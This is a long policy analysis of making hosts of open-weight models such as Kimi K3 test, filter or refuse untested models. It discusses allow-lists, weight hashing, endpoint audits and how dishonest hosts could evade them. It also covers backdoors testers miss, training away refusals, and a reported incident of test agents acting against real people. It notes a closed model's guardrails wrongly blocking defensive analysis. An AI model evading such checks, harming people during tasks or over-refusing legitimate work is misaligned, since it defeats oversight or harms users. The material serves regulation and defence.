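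*The ATOM Report* filters out abnormal jumps in the daily download numbers, which reduces the crudest distortions. But filtering can't show whether a downloaded file ended up on a laptop, at a bank or at a host such as DeepInfra.

Surveys measure how many developers use open models, but they don't separate hosted use from local use or large models from small ones. SlashData found that 79% of developers who add AI to their products use open models, compared with 71% who use closed ones, and that 51% of the open-model users run them in production. Someone running a small Gemma model on a gaming graphics card and someone calling K3 through Bedrock both count as users of open models.

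SlashData's respondents complained about the burden of running the models themselves, especially deployment, scaling and maintenance, which a host would handle. Production use of open models also hardly varies with company size, ranging from 53% to 57% across small and large organisations. If much of this use were self-hosted on expensive servers, large companies would probably be well ahead. This is only a hint, because small companies may run small models and large ones may use hosts.

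Chip counts also fail to separate hosts from self-hosters. The makers of vLLM and of SGLang, a rival program, each claim that their software runs on about 400,000 chips in production, or roughly 2% of the world's supply. But Baseten uses both programs in its hosting business, so the counts include hosts' chips as well as self-hosters'. There is no good figure for the share of open-model use that is self-hosted, either for all models or for frontier-scale ones alone.

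### Fewer companies further down

The layers beneath the hosts are much more concentrated. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick point out that four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the cloud market, though that figure covers cloud services of every kind. China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign customers, so Chinese models used abroad depend heavily on American hardware.

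They see this as a contradiction in American policy. The Trump administration wants to export American chips and wants American models to win, but hosts rent capacity in data centres full of those chips and use it to serve Chinese models cheaply. In November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips outside China, but American hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks could still serve Chinese models. The Chinese developers profit too. Moonshot requires any company that serves K3 and has more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it.

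Chip design is the layer with the fewest companies, but it is a poor place to enforce a testing requirement. Nvidia sells a chip once and normally cannot see which models the buyer later runs on it. Data centre owners have a continuing relationship with their customers and could cut off a host that broke the law, even if they cannot always see what it runs. The host layer has more companies and changes more, but it is the first layer above chips where a company ordinarily knows which model it is serving. Some companies work at several layers. Amazon designs chips, owns data centres, runs Bedrock and develops Ergo, so a duty on Amazon could draw on its knowledge from all of these layers.

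### How far the figures support premise 2

Nobody has shown that most use of small models runs through hosts, and the low cost of running them at home makes it doubtful. For popular mid-priced models such as V4.1 Flash, independent hosts carry a large part of the traffic, but the developer's own service carried more of the routed traffic on the best-documented day. It is more plausible that most use of K3 and K3.1 Pro runs through hosts, because self-hosting makes little financial sense at ordinary volumes and hosts can undercut the developer's price. The only direct evidence for this is one declining curve for Moonshot's service.

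Part of the uncertainty would be easy to remove. Vantage's *Methodology* explains that OpenRouter publishes token counts for each host and each model, so adding up the figures for all twenty K3 hosts over several months would show how K3's routed traffic divides between Moonshot and the other hosts. Usage under direct contracts is harder to measure. A regulator would need hosts to report their monthly volume for each base model, counting fine-tunes under the model they came from. Moonshot has a partial list of the big hosts from its licence negotiations, but a regulator could hardly count on Moonshot's help.

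Measuring self-hosting would require figures from compute providers on how many customers rent enough chips at once to hold a model of K3's size, and what they use them for. Even those figures would probably understate the share of self-hosting under a duty to refuse. Nearly any host will currently serve K3 to anyone who pays, so few people have a reason to rent a cluster for it.

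## What a testing duty on hosts could consist of

Few of the hosts that serve Kimi K3 claim to have tested it. A law could change this by giving hosts one or more of six duties. These duties are easy to confuse because they would all fall on the same companies, but only two would forbid hosts from serving an untested model.

| Duty | What the host must do | What happens to an untested model |
|---|---|---|
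| Allow-list | Serve a covered model only if it is on an official list of assessed models | Every host refuses it until somebody has tested it |
| Own testing | Test each covered model before offering it | Each host refuses it until that host has tested it |
| Guarantee and liability | Vouch for the model's security and pay for harm it helps to cause | Hosts may serve it at their own financial risk |
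| Safeguards | Filter requests and answers, and watch for misuse | Hosts serve it with filters |
| Customer checks | Verify who customers are and keep records | Hosts serve it to people they can identify |
| Withdrawal | Stop serving a model when a regulator orders it | Hosts serve it until an order arrives |

Safeguards and customer checks would be worth having even for a model that had passed every test, because they make misuse harder to commit or easier to investigate. But a host could comply with both without anyone finding out what the model can do. Liability might lead to testing if hosts or their insurers expect a test to cost less than a lawsuit. A withdrawal duty can't make anyone test a model before release, but an allow-list still needs a withdrawal duty alongside it because some dangers only show up in use.

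### From compute providers to hosts

Proposals to regulate AI through cloud companies first targeted training. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted compute providers to identify any customer whose total computing operations exceed a threshold, keep records, look out for fraud and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. Providers can work out the number of operations from the chip-hours on the customer's bill. Egan and Heim preferred this to controls on chip sales because a cloud company can cut off access to its chips at any time, which nobody can do once a chip has been exported.

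That last advantage carries over to inference, which Egan and Heim left outside their scope, but the threshold does not. K3 needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, roughly two for each active weight. A full attempt at the British institute's simulated network attack may use up to 100 million tokens, or about 2 × 10^19 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its main reporting threshold for training at 10^26, about five million times as many. A rule that covers only heavy users of computing power would miss the attacker, so a duty on hosts has to depend on which model the customer uses, however little they use it.

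Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave compute providers four roles. As securers they protect weights from theft, as record-keepers they store information about who used how much computing power, as verifiers they check customers and what they run, and as enforcers they cut off those who break the rules. One of the paper's examples of enforcement is refusing to deploy an unlicensed model, which is very close to an allow-list. But Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could easily close an account but could not yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

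Unlike a compute provider, a host chose the model and loaded the weights, so it can drop that model from its catalogue without reading anybody's data. Checking customers is harder for a host because it may have a very large number of small ones. A host mostly doesn't need to act as a securer, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. Heim and colleagues excluded services that sell ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, but added that the same roles could help if lawmakers wanted to regulate those services too.

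Two American attempts to make such duties law failed. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American compute providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models. It had not finalised the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting part. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down whatever those customers were training or running. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, omitted the cluster duties. Both proposals dealt with renting out machines and would hardly have applied to a host that sells only K3's outputs.

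### Testing without the developer

An allow-list is workable only if someone can test a model whose developer is unknown or refuses to help. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service or any other host's. It checked its setup by reproducing the scores Z.ai had published on two benchmarks. Z.ai released the model on 16 June. CAISI completed the assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July, 31 days after the release.

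CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests for help with hacking. But it never refused when asked to develop exploits as an ordinary technical task, which is consistent with SaferAI's findings. The biology results are less useful to a regulator because CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right.

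The joint assessment of K3 came out a week after the launch, but it was narrower, because UK AISI and CAISI could not yet download the weights and had to test a copy that someone else was running. The Chrome exploit tasks gave credit in stages, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. In the simulated network, K3 averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

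Within a week, governments knew that K3 was more dangerous than the best earlier open model and well behind the best closed ones. They knew this only roughly, because K3's overall cyber rating came from the exploit tasks alone. Scores on those tasks also vary a little between tests. In its own assessment, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, not 24%. A difference of that size doesn't affect the ranking, but it could determine whether a model close to a pass mark passes.

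More testing time would still leave some questions unanswered. AISI thinks its usual set-up slightly underestimates open models because it doesn't optimise for them, and CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals trained away. A skilled attacker would optimise for the model and train away its refusals. Testers are also unlikely to find a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, unless they happen to try that phrase.

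Some facts about a model are known only to its developer. Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A tester can measure how well the model attacks computers but cannot confirm why it is not better at this, and so has little idea how easily further training by someone else would restore the missing skill. An anonymous developer would not provide even an unverified explanation.

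### What a model would have to pass

Two proposals of August 2026 would give testing commercial consequences. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argues that every model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control before anyone may offer it in the United States. A model would have to leave the market if later testing revealed a flaw. The tester could be CAISI with a network of approved auditors, an industry body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, or an international agency. The article does not specify which companies would have to refuse a failed model. If the big clouds had to, as MacCarthy suggests, they would have an allow-list of models that had passed and a duty to withdraw any that later failed.

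Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* starts with voluntary standards aimed first at cloud providers and software companies. NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, can already publish such standards but cannot make them binding. Hosts would adopt them because large customers and auditors expected it, and government purchasing rules would later require them. NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information took this route and is now a condition of defence contracts. Hosts whose customers are individuals and start-ups would face the least pressure, because those customers rarely employ auditors.

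The proposed standards would cover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), hijacking by hidden instructions, backdoors, and loyalty to a foreign government's views. Apart from jailbreaks, these mostly concern the safety of the host's customer. A model could do well on all of them and still write exploits for a customer who asked, so a standard meant to enforce safety testing would also have to cover dangerous capabilities.

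Neither proposal sets a pass mark, and an allow-list can't work without one. The K3 assessment did not conclude that the model had passed or failed. If a regulator failed every model that could complete the simulated network attack, K3 would fail, because it did so once in ten attempts. But so would four publicly released closed models, the best two of which completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten. A regulator might excuse those models because their developers keep them behind filters, which the institutes had switched off for the test. The regulator would then find it hard to explain why a host could not offer K3 behind equally good filters.

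A sensible list would therefore have a middle category for models that hosts may serve only with specified safeguards, such as filters and monitoring. K3 on a large cloud would then be about as controlled as a closed model. People who download the weights could still avoid these safeguards, but a ban on hosting would not stop them either.

### What hosts do now

Hosts' current testing falls well short of this. Microsoft announced that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it. According to Just Security, no other major provider has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model. In its documentation, Microsoft says it evaluates the models it sells directly, while all others in its catalogue "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". It advises customers to run their own safety evaluations for both.

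The warning is not specific to Chinese models, since the unevaluated group includes Anthropic's models and the evaluated group includes DeepSeek models that Microsoft sells directly. The evaluated group is the smaller one, as Microsoft says models from partners and the community make up the vast majority of its catalogue of more than 1,900. Nvidia takes a similar position on K3. It describes the model as ready for commercial use but says on Moonshot AI's page in its catalogue that it neither owns nor developed it.

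Microsoft also has parts of the other duties in place. By default, it filters many hosted language models for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but customers can switch these filters off, and none of the four categories is aimed at exploits or pathogens. For the models Microsoft sells directly, only certain customers may ask to change the filters or the abuse monitoring, and they need approval. Microsoft also publishes a leaderboard that scores models on a test of hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. The leaderboard is meant to help customers choose a model, and a high score does not keep a model out of the catalogue.

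Hosts can already refuse one model to one group of customers. Microsoft's terms bar individuals and companies based in the EU from using Meta's multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. The same terms require customers to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of Llama. A liability duty would have to contend with contracts like this, which shift the risk to the customer.

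Safeguards also vary between hosts of the same model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, and through another host that had none, so users could avoid the filter by changing hosts. Comparing the two sets of results can't isolate the filter's effect, because the model's reasoning was on in only one of the two tests.

Stricter filters also hinder defenders. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing, Hugging Face tried to use a closed American model to help analyse the attack. According to Just Security, that model's guardrails misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A duty on hosts would not have prevented Hugging Face from doing this, but a smaller victim without suitable machines would have needed a host.

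### An anonymous model's first month

Suppose an account with no history uploads a model with three trillion weights on the first day of a month. The model's page lists scores close to K3.1 Pro's but names no company. In K3's format, the files take up about 1.7 TB, which fits on one server with eight of the newest chips. If the common serving programs support the model's design, a host could offer it within a day or two.

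Under an allow-list, a large cloud and a small host both see on the first day that the model is big enough to be covered and isn't on the list, so they don't offer it. Their only cost is lost sales. The router has slightly more to do, because it also has to block the model if a host in another country offers it through the router.

No developer will apply for a test, so the law must let somebody else request one. The large cloud has a commercial reason to request it and could lend the chips. A preliminary result would be ready after a week if the test moved as fast as the K3 assessment. A fuller result would be ready on day 22 and public on day 31 if it moved as fast as the GLM-5.2 assessment. If the model passes, the large cloud, the small host and the router can all add it on the same day.

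If each host has to do its own testing, the large cloud has the chips and security staff to run public cyber tests in the first week, and could perhaps find biologists by the end of the month. The small host must pay an auditor or not host the model. The router runs no models, so the law would presumably let it rely on its hosts' results.

Letting hosts test the model themselves would create a bad incentive, because a company that profits from the model would decide whether it passes. Suppose nineteen careful hosts are still testing on day ten, while a careless one finished on day two. Only the careless host is available, so the router sends every customer there. An official set of tests and approved auditors would reduce the problem, but they would also start to turn the duty into an allow-list.

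Having many hosts run offensive tests is also dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents being tested took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters, as it does to find out what models can do. According to MacCarthy, a specialist testing company's misconfiguration caused Meta's accident. If specialists make such mistakes, a small host testing its first model probably will too.

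A liability rule would not forbid hosts from offering a model on the day it is released. A large cloud has the most to lose and will probably wait, especially as it cannot share the risk with an unknown developer. A small host may not wait, because it can lose only what it owns. If it owns $5 million and the model helps to cause $100 million of damage, the other $95 million of liability does not deter it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A liability rule could therefore move the model from the most careful hosts to the least careful.

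Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to see test results before covering the small host. The router would operate as before unless the law made it liable too. Nobody would know after a month whether the rule was working, because court cases take years. The victim would also have to show which host's copy of the model the attacker had used, which is possible only if hosts keep records.

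If hosts are serving the model when a government test on day 22 finds that it can reliably complete the network attack, a regulator could use a withdrawal duty to have it removed from every host within hours. The order would have to name the model, because its maker is unknown. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the Trump administration has considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, a list of companies that American firms need a licence to supply. That wouldn't work here, because a listing has to name a company.

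### Which models the duty covers

AI rules usually set their threshold by the amount of computing used in training. A host can't work this out for an anonymous model, because the files show how many weights it has but not how much text it was trained on. The number of weights is itself a poor measure of danger, since K3 and K3.1 Pro have the same number but differ considerably in ability. A threshold of two trillion weights would also have missed Ergo, which beat K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private software tasks.

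Even so, size is a good place to start, because a host can check it from the files in a minute. The duty could apply automatically to models above a low threshold, say 500 billion weights, and a quick test of general ability could exempt the weak ones within days. Such scores appear quickly; *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported independent benchmark results the day after the launch. The regulator could add smaller models by name if they turned out to be dangerous.

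Egan and Heim wanted their threshold to change over time, and this one would have to come down as smaller models improve.

### Who pays, and whether small hosts could comply

The most common objection to rules like these is that only the largest companies can afford to follow them, and this is true of a duty on each host to do its own testing. Suppose a thorough test costs $500,000. Computing would be a small part of that. Renting 32 chips for a month costs about $58,000 at Hyperstack's ordinary rate, and AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46. The rest would go to specialists and to building tests that are not in models' training data.

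At the $0.16 per million tokens that DeepInfra was earning on OpenRouter, a host has to serve about three trillion tokens to take in the $500,000 that one test costs. Based on OpenRouter traffic for V4.1 Flash on 27 November, that would take DeepInfra less than two days and Novita, a smaller host, nearly four weeks, without subtracting the cost of chips. Small hosts would stop offering new large models, and the big clouds, some of which sell models of their own, would face less competition.

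An allow-list avoids most of this, because a model's skills come from its weights and every host of a model can load the same ones. One public test can therefore serve all of them if a regulator can confirm which weights each host is running. Twenty hosts testing separately would spend $10 million in total to get the same result. Just Security puts the cost of a properly staffed CAISI, with regular tests of Chinese models, at $60 million a year. That is about 3% of the combined revenue of just two hosts, Together AI and Fireworks, so a small levy in proportion to revenue could pay for it without driving any host out of the market.

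Safeguards are different, because each host has its own. CAISI cautions that tests run through a host's service may give different results from CAISI's own tests, particularly on safeguards. If a model is listed only on condition that hosts filter it, somebody has to check the filters at all twenty hosts. This would still be far cheaper than twenty capability tests, since the regulator could send every host the same set of forbidden requests, and small hosts could buy a filter that had already passed. But it is a continuing cost, and it would be harder for a company with ten employees to bear than for Amazon.

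Delay is the more serious weakness of an allow-list. The institutes can test quickly, as CAISI did when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in the month of its release, but publishing the results may take much longer. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, and the results then sat in the Commerce Department for months. Under an allow-list, a similar delay would keep a model off every American host, which would benefit companies that sell closed models.

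The law could set a deadline, after which hosts would be allowed to serve the model with safeguards until the regulator decided. But if the institute lacked the budget for enough staff, models would get through untested. CAISI published five reports on Chinese open models between January 2025 and August 2026. An allow-list would need a report on every large release from any country, and K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo all came out within about six weeks.

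## How a host or a regulator can tell which model is running

An allow-list permits particular models, so hosts and regulators need to know whether the weights on a machine are the ones that passed testing. A cryptographic hash makes this easy to check for an unaltered published file. The hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the file, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. A regulator could publish the hashes of the 96 Kimi K3 files it had tested, and any host could check its own copy against them in under an hour.

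Hashes suit an allow-list much better than a list of banned models. Anyone can get a banned model past a hash check by changing one weight very slightly. Under an allow-list, the changed file matches no entry, so the host has to refuse it if it is big enough for the duty to cover.

Under an allow-list, hosts would also have to refuse many harmless variants. Most of Fireworks' volume, for example, comes from fine-tunes, and a regulator will have seen the hashes of hardly any of them. An allow-list therefore needs rules on when a variant can rely on the test of the model it came from.

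### Variants of a tested model

Rounding a model's weights discards information, so a quantised copy should be no better at cyberattacks or biology than the original. If the original passed because it lacked dangerous skills, that result can carry over to the copy. A fail should carry over too, until someone shows that the copy has lost the dangerous skill. Rounding might also weaken refusals, so the copy would need a short retest if the original passed partly because it refused dangerous requests.

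A host that makes the copy itself can record the procedure, and an inspector can usually repeat it and compare hashes. If the copy comes from a stranger, somebody has to check that it was really made from the original. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tested three statistical methods on small models of 3 to 9 billion weights. None could reliably tell 8-bit copies of a Mistral and a Gemma model from the originals by their answers, though the methods did better with 4-bit copies. A copy that answers so much like the original probably has much the same skills, but it could still contain a backdoor.

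Fine-tunes are harder because further training can add skills as well as remove refusals. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that someone can add a dangerous skill unintentionally, by making a legitimate improvement that also has a harmful use. If direct regulation proves necessary, they would aim it at developers whose changes are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Those developers might have to test for new dangerous capabilities.

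One way to find those modifiers is to compare the computing used for the fine-tune with the computing used to train the original. A fine-tune that took less than, say, 1% as much would keep the original's result. A host can apply this rule to customers who fine-tune on its own machines, because it bills them for the chips, but it can't work out the percentage from a finished file. The rule also misses dangerous changes that take very little computing, such as training away refusals and perhaps restoring the hacking skills that Moonshot says it cut from K3.1 Pro.

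A better rule is to measure the change in capability. The host would run a short set of dangerous tasks on the fine-tune, and a full retest would follow only if it did clearly better than the original model. At AISI's estimate of $46 per attempt for GLM-5.2, ten attempts at the simulated network attack would cost $460. That is cheap for one fine-tune, but testing a thousand would cost $460,000, so a host with many small customers would need a cheaper first screen or a random sample. Testers could also save a lot of work by training away the original model's refusals before testing it. If the model passes without them, a fine-tune that only removes refusals needs no new test.

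A merge combines the weights of two models with the same structure, for example by averaging them. Merging needs no training, so a rule based on extra computing would miss every merge. But merging two models that each passed might produce one with the skills of both. A merge should therefore go through the same short set of tasks as a fine-tune, and it should count as untested if either parent is untested.

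Renaming a model does not change its hash, so a host can recognise an unaltered file under any name. If someone has altered the weights, the host can compare them with those of known models, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. An outsider who can only ask the model questions has weaker evidence. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) compared 94 models by their one-word answers to requests such as naming a colour. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. That does not prove that one came from the other, but nobody would need proof if an allow-list covered Palmyra X5, because Writer would have to either name a tested base model or wait for Palmyra X5 to be tested.

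A customer may also upload weights to a private endpoint. Because the host has to load the files, it can hash them and count the weights before serving them. It can then apply the same rules as it does to its public catalogue. Neither check shows what data the customer used for training. But if the customer brings a sealed package with its own serving program, the host can no longer see which model it is running and is in the same position as a compute provider.

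### What a compute provider can see

Compute providers normally don't look at their customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues listed what providers can see instead. The table applies that list to a customer running K3 on rented chips.

| What the provider can see | What it would suggest | How the customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is paying | By giving false details |
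| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Whether K3 would fit | Hardly at all, because the bill depends on it |
| Network traffic | A download of about 1.56 TB, then small amounts of text | By fetching the files in stages |
| Power use and chip activity | Inference and not training | By changing the workload, which slows it down |
| Code, weights and prompts | Exactly which model is running | No need, as long as the provider does not look |

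Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could probably recognise large-scale training and inference from such data. They cite a program that distinguished between AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a real data centre. A 5% error rate may also be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

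Later programs are more accurate. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings from a chip every second, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, their program distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of those other jobs as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest jobs, which the researchers had disguised in ways new to the program.

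Whoever controls a machine's software can fake these readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A regulator that distrusts a data centre could use such a probe, but would need physical access to the machines.

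Both studies were mainly about detecting hidden training, but a testing duty depends on which model is running. A bank using a listed copy of K3 and a gang using an untested fine-tune of it would both show up as inference.

Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that used finer measurements to tell families of inference jobs apart with 87–93% accuracy, but it made the jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack called Energon, which used ordinary power and temperature readings to identify the family and main settings of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Such signals probably depend far more on a model's structure than on the values of its weights, so K3 and the more capable K3.1 Pro would presumably give almost identical readings.

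A provider's best evidence is circumstantial. If a customer rents enough chips to hold a frontier-scale model, downloads about the right amount of data and then runs inference, the provider has good reason to ask which model is running, but can't easily check the answer.

### What encrypted computing changes

Many recent AI chips support confidential computing, which runs a customer's work in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read. This could make it harder or easier to identify which model is running.

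Confidential computing makes identification harder because the provider can no longer inspect the code or weights, even with a court order. The provider may also lose much of its indirect evidence, because Nvidia responded to Energon by recommending that chip readings be switched off in confidential-computing deployments. Billing records would still show how many chips the customer rented and for how long.

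A sealed chip could make identification easier because it can sign a statement of which software it has loaded. If that software hashes the weights, the customer can prove that it is running a listed model without showing the provider anything else. Heim and colleagues thought further development could make such proofs practical. A customer with an untested model would not volunteer a proof, so the law would have to make it a condition of service. For example, compute providers might offer sealed machines big enough for K3 only to customers who prove what they have loaded. That would give compute providers nearly the same knowledge as hosts, but only if they also stopped customers from avoiding the proof by choosing unsealed machines.

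### Checking a host from outside

A regulator may not want to rely on a host's statement about which model it is serving. Because the weights are open, the regulator can run its own copy of the stated model and compare its answers with the host's.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares a host's output with that of a reference copy of the same model. The tester gives both the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages, collects about ten continuations of each, and measures how much the two sets of text differ. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints (each a host's service for one model) run by nine companies, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that the output of 11 differed from that of Meta's published Llama weights.

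Those 11 endpoints may still have been running the advertised models. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's name is not enough to identify a hosted service, because hosts of the same model differ in quantisation, text limits and safety filters. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did.

Hosts also add hidden instructions before the user's message, which change the answers without changing the weights. *AgentProv* (2026) found that these instructions cause text comparisons to flag honest hosts. According to Parikh's summary of those results, when a host had added instructions, the method of Gao and colleagues wrongly rejected honest models 67% of the time, and the rank-based test 53%. These error rates are too high for a regulator to impose fines on this evidence alone. *AgentProv* instead offers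 the model a set of software tools and records which ones it uses. This method detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

Parikh avoids part of the problem by looking for the known model whose answers are most similar, so a small difference does not count as a failure. In tests, 40 one-word answers were enough to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. In October 2026, Parikh asked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter the same 96 questions, four times each, and found that 92 of the endpoints matched the advertised model. The audit cost $7.20.

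One of the four exceptions was a clear substitution. An endpoint advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked, and charged for exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would have used. The provider insisted that it was serving Meta's official release, but six days after Parikh reported the finding, the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter. Another exception was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off. Parikh could not reach a conclusion about the other two, one of which was the developer's own service.

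This suggests that outright substitution is rare among OpenRouter's hosts, at least for the 13 models Parikh covered. It does not show that hosts have become more honest since 2024, because Gao and colleagues looked for any difference, not just substitution. Parikh's method can only identify models it already has data on, so it assigns a new model to its nearest relative. This matters for safety testing because a fine-tune with better hacking skills might well name the same colours and villains as its base model and be identified as the original.

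For continuous checks, *Token Arena* (2026) scores each endpoint out of 100 by how closely its answers to 1,024 prompts match those from the developer's own API. It treats a score below 95 as a sign that the host has quantised or modified the model. An anonymous or leaked model has no developer API to compare against, so the regulator would have to keep a reference copy running, which for K3 means renting at least eight of the newest chips.

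A dishonest host could recognise a published set of questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also fine-tune another model to imitate the expected answers, which researchers have already done, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). Or it could swap the model for only a fraction of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect. When an honest host changes its settings, all of its answers shift slightly, whereas occasional substitution leaves most of them unchanged and produces a few that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give.

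These audits mostly look for hosts that save money by serving something cheaper than they advertise. A host evading a testing rule would instead want to sell an untested model that customers prefer to the permitted ones. Customers are unlikely to seek out such a model unless they know it is there, so the host has to tell them, and an inspector can pose as a customer. This would not catch a private deal between a host and one trusted client. To catch that, the regulator needs the power to arrive unannounced and hash the files on the host's machines. Outside audits can help it decide which hosts to visit.

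### How much of this is ready to use

Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for governing inference, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Commercial services already provide a technical basis for fifteen of them, through features such as usage records, output filters and limits on how many requests a customer can make.

That number is misleading if the aim is to identify models, because the three mechanisms that would prove which model produced an answer are all among the other five. Ansari estimates that signed statements from sealed chips about what they are running are two to three years away, because chips and some clouds support them but none of the large AI services offers them with its models. Signed certificates for each answer are perhaps five to ten years away.

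Zero-knowledge proofs would show mathematically that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which one such proof took 41 minutes for a model with 68 million weights, whereas K3 has about 40,000 times as many.

Ansari also judged how well each of the twenty mechanisms would work against different opponents. Nine were adequate against a company with few resources that runs models dishonestly, two against a moderately capable one, and none against a state, which can run a model on its own machines and ignore the services where these mechanisms operate. The drop from nine to two is more worrying than the failure against states, because a duty on hosts could not stop a state from running a public model anyway. The drop suggests that rules that work on a careless small host may fail against a competent one that is determined to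 cheat.

These ratings are Ansari's informed opinion, based on research papers and the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter look at Amazon Bedrock. The sample included none of the specialist hosts, such as DeepInfra, that serve most open models. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Both figures are rough because they are based on only seven items.

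The second rater did not check the ratings against opponents, and Ansari identifies some of those ratings as needing reconsideration. The count of fifteen is more trustworthy, since anyone can look up whether a company sells a product. But Ansari uses "deployable" to mean only that such a product exists, not that it would satisfy a regulator.

### Privacy

Identifying a model does not require reading users' prompts. Hashes come from the weights, chip counts come from the bill, and outside auditors send the model their own questions. Monitoring for misuse does require reading prompts, because a host has to see what people write to notice that someone is asking for an exploit. Ansari thinks that watching individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that it is unsettled whether privacy law allows monitoring as detailed as enforcement would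 need.

The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against a duty to monitor users than against an allow-list. A legislature that rejected monitoring could still require hosts to serve only tested models. The objection also applies to any rule that made compute providers search their customers' files for weights, a practice Heim and colleagues regard as unacceptable. Signed statements from sealed chips would largely avoid that problem.

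*RouteScan* (2026) offers a possible compromise between detecting misuse and keeping requests private. Its method flags harmful requests without seeing the text, using chip measurements of which experts a mixture-of-experts model activates. Given one harmful and one harmless request, it would rank the harmful one as more suspicious at least 91% of the time.

Measuring which experts a model uses can compromise privacy. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes another system, MoEcho, which reconstructed a model's answers from the sequence of experts it had used. *RouteScan* combines its measurements in a way that withstood its developers' attempts at reconstruction, but a better attack may succeed. Until there is stronger evidence that detailed records of expert activity are private, the law should protect them as carefully as prompts.

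## United States law and the attempts to restrict hosting

Most of the large hosts are American companies, so a duty on hosts would depend mainly on American law. As of December 2026, no American law requires a host to test a model or to refuse an untested one. The Trump administration has considered restricting hosts more than once, but it aimed to keep out Chinese models. A testing requirement would also have to cover models from France, Amazon and developers nobody can identify.

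### The draft hosting order of 2025

The nearest thing to a duty on hosts was an executive order that the White House considered in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, the order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List and circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning, which would have discouraged companies from using the models without forbidding it.

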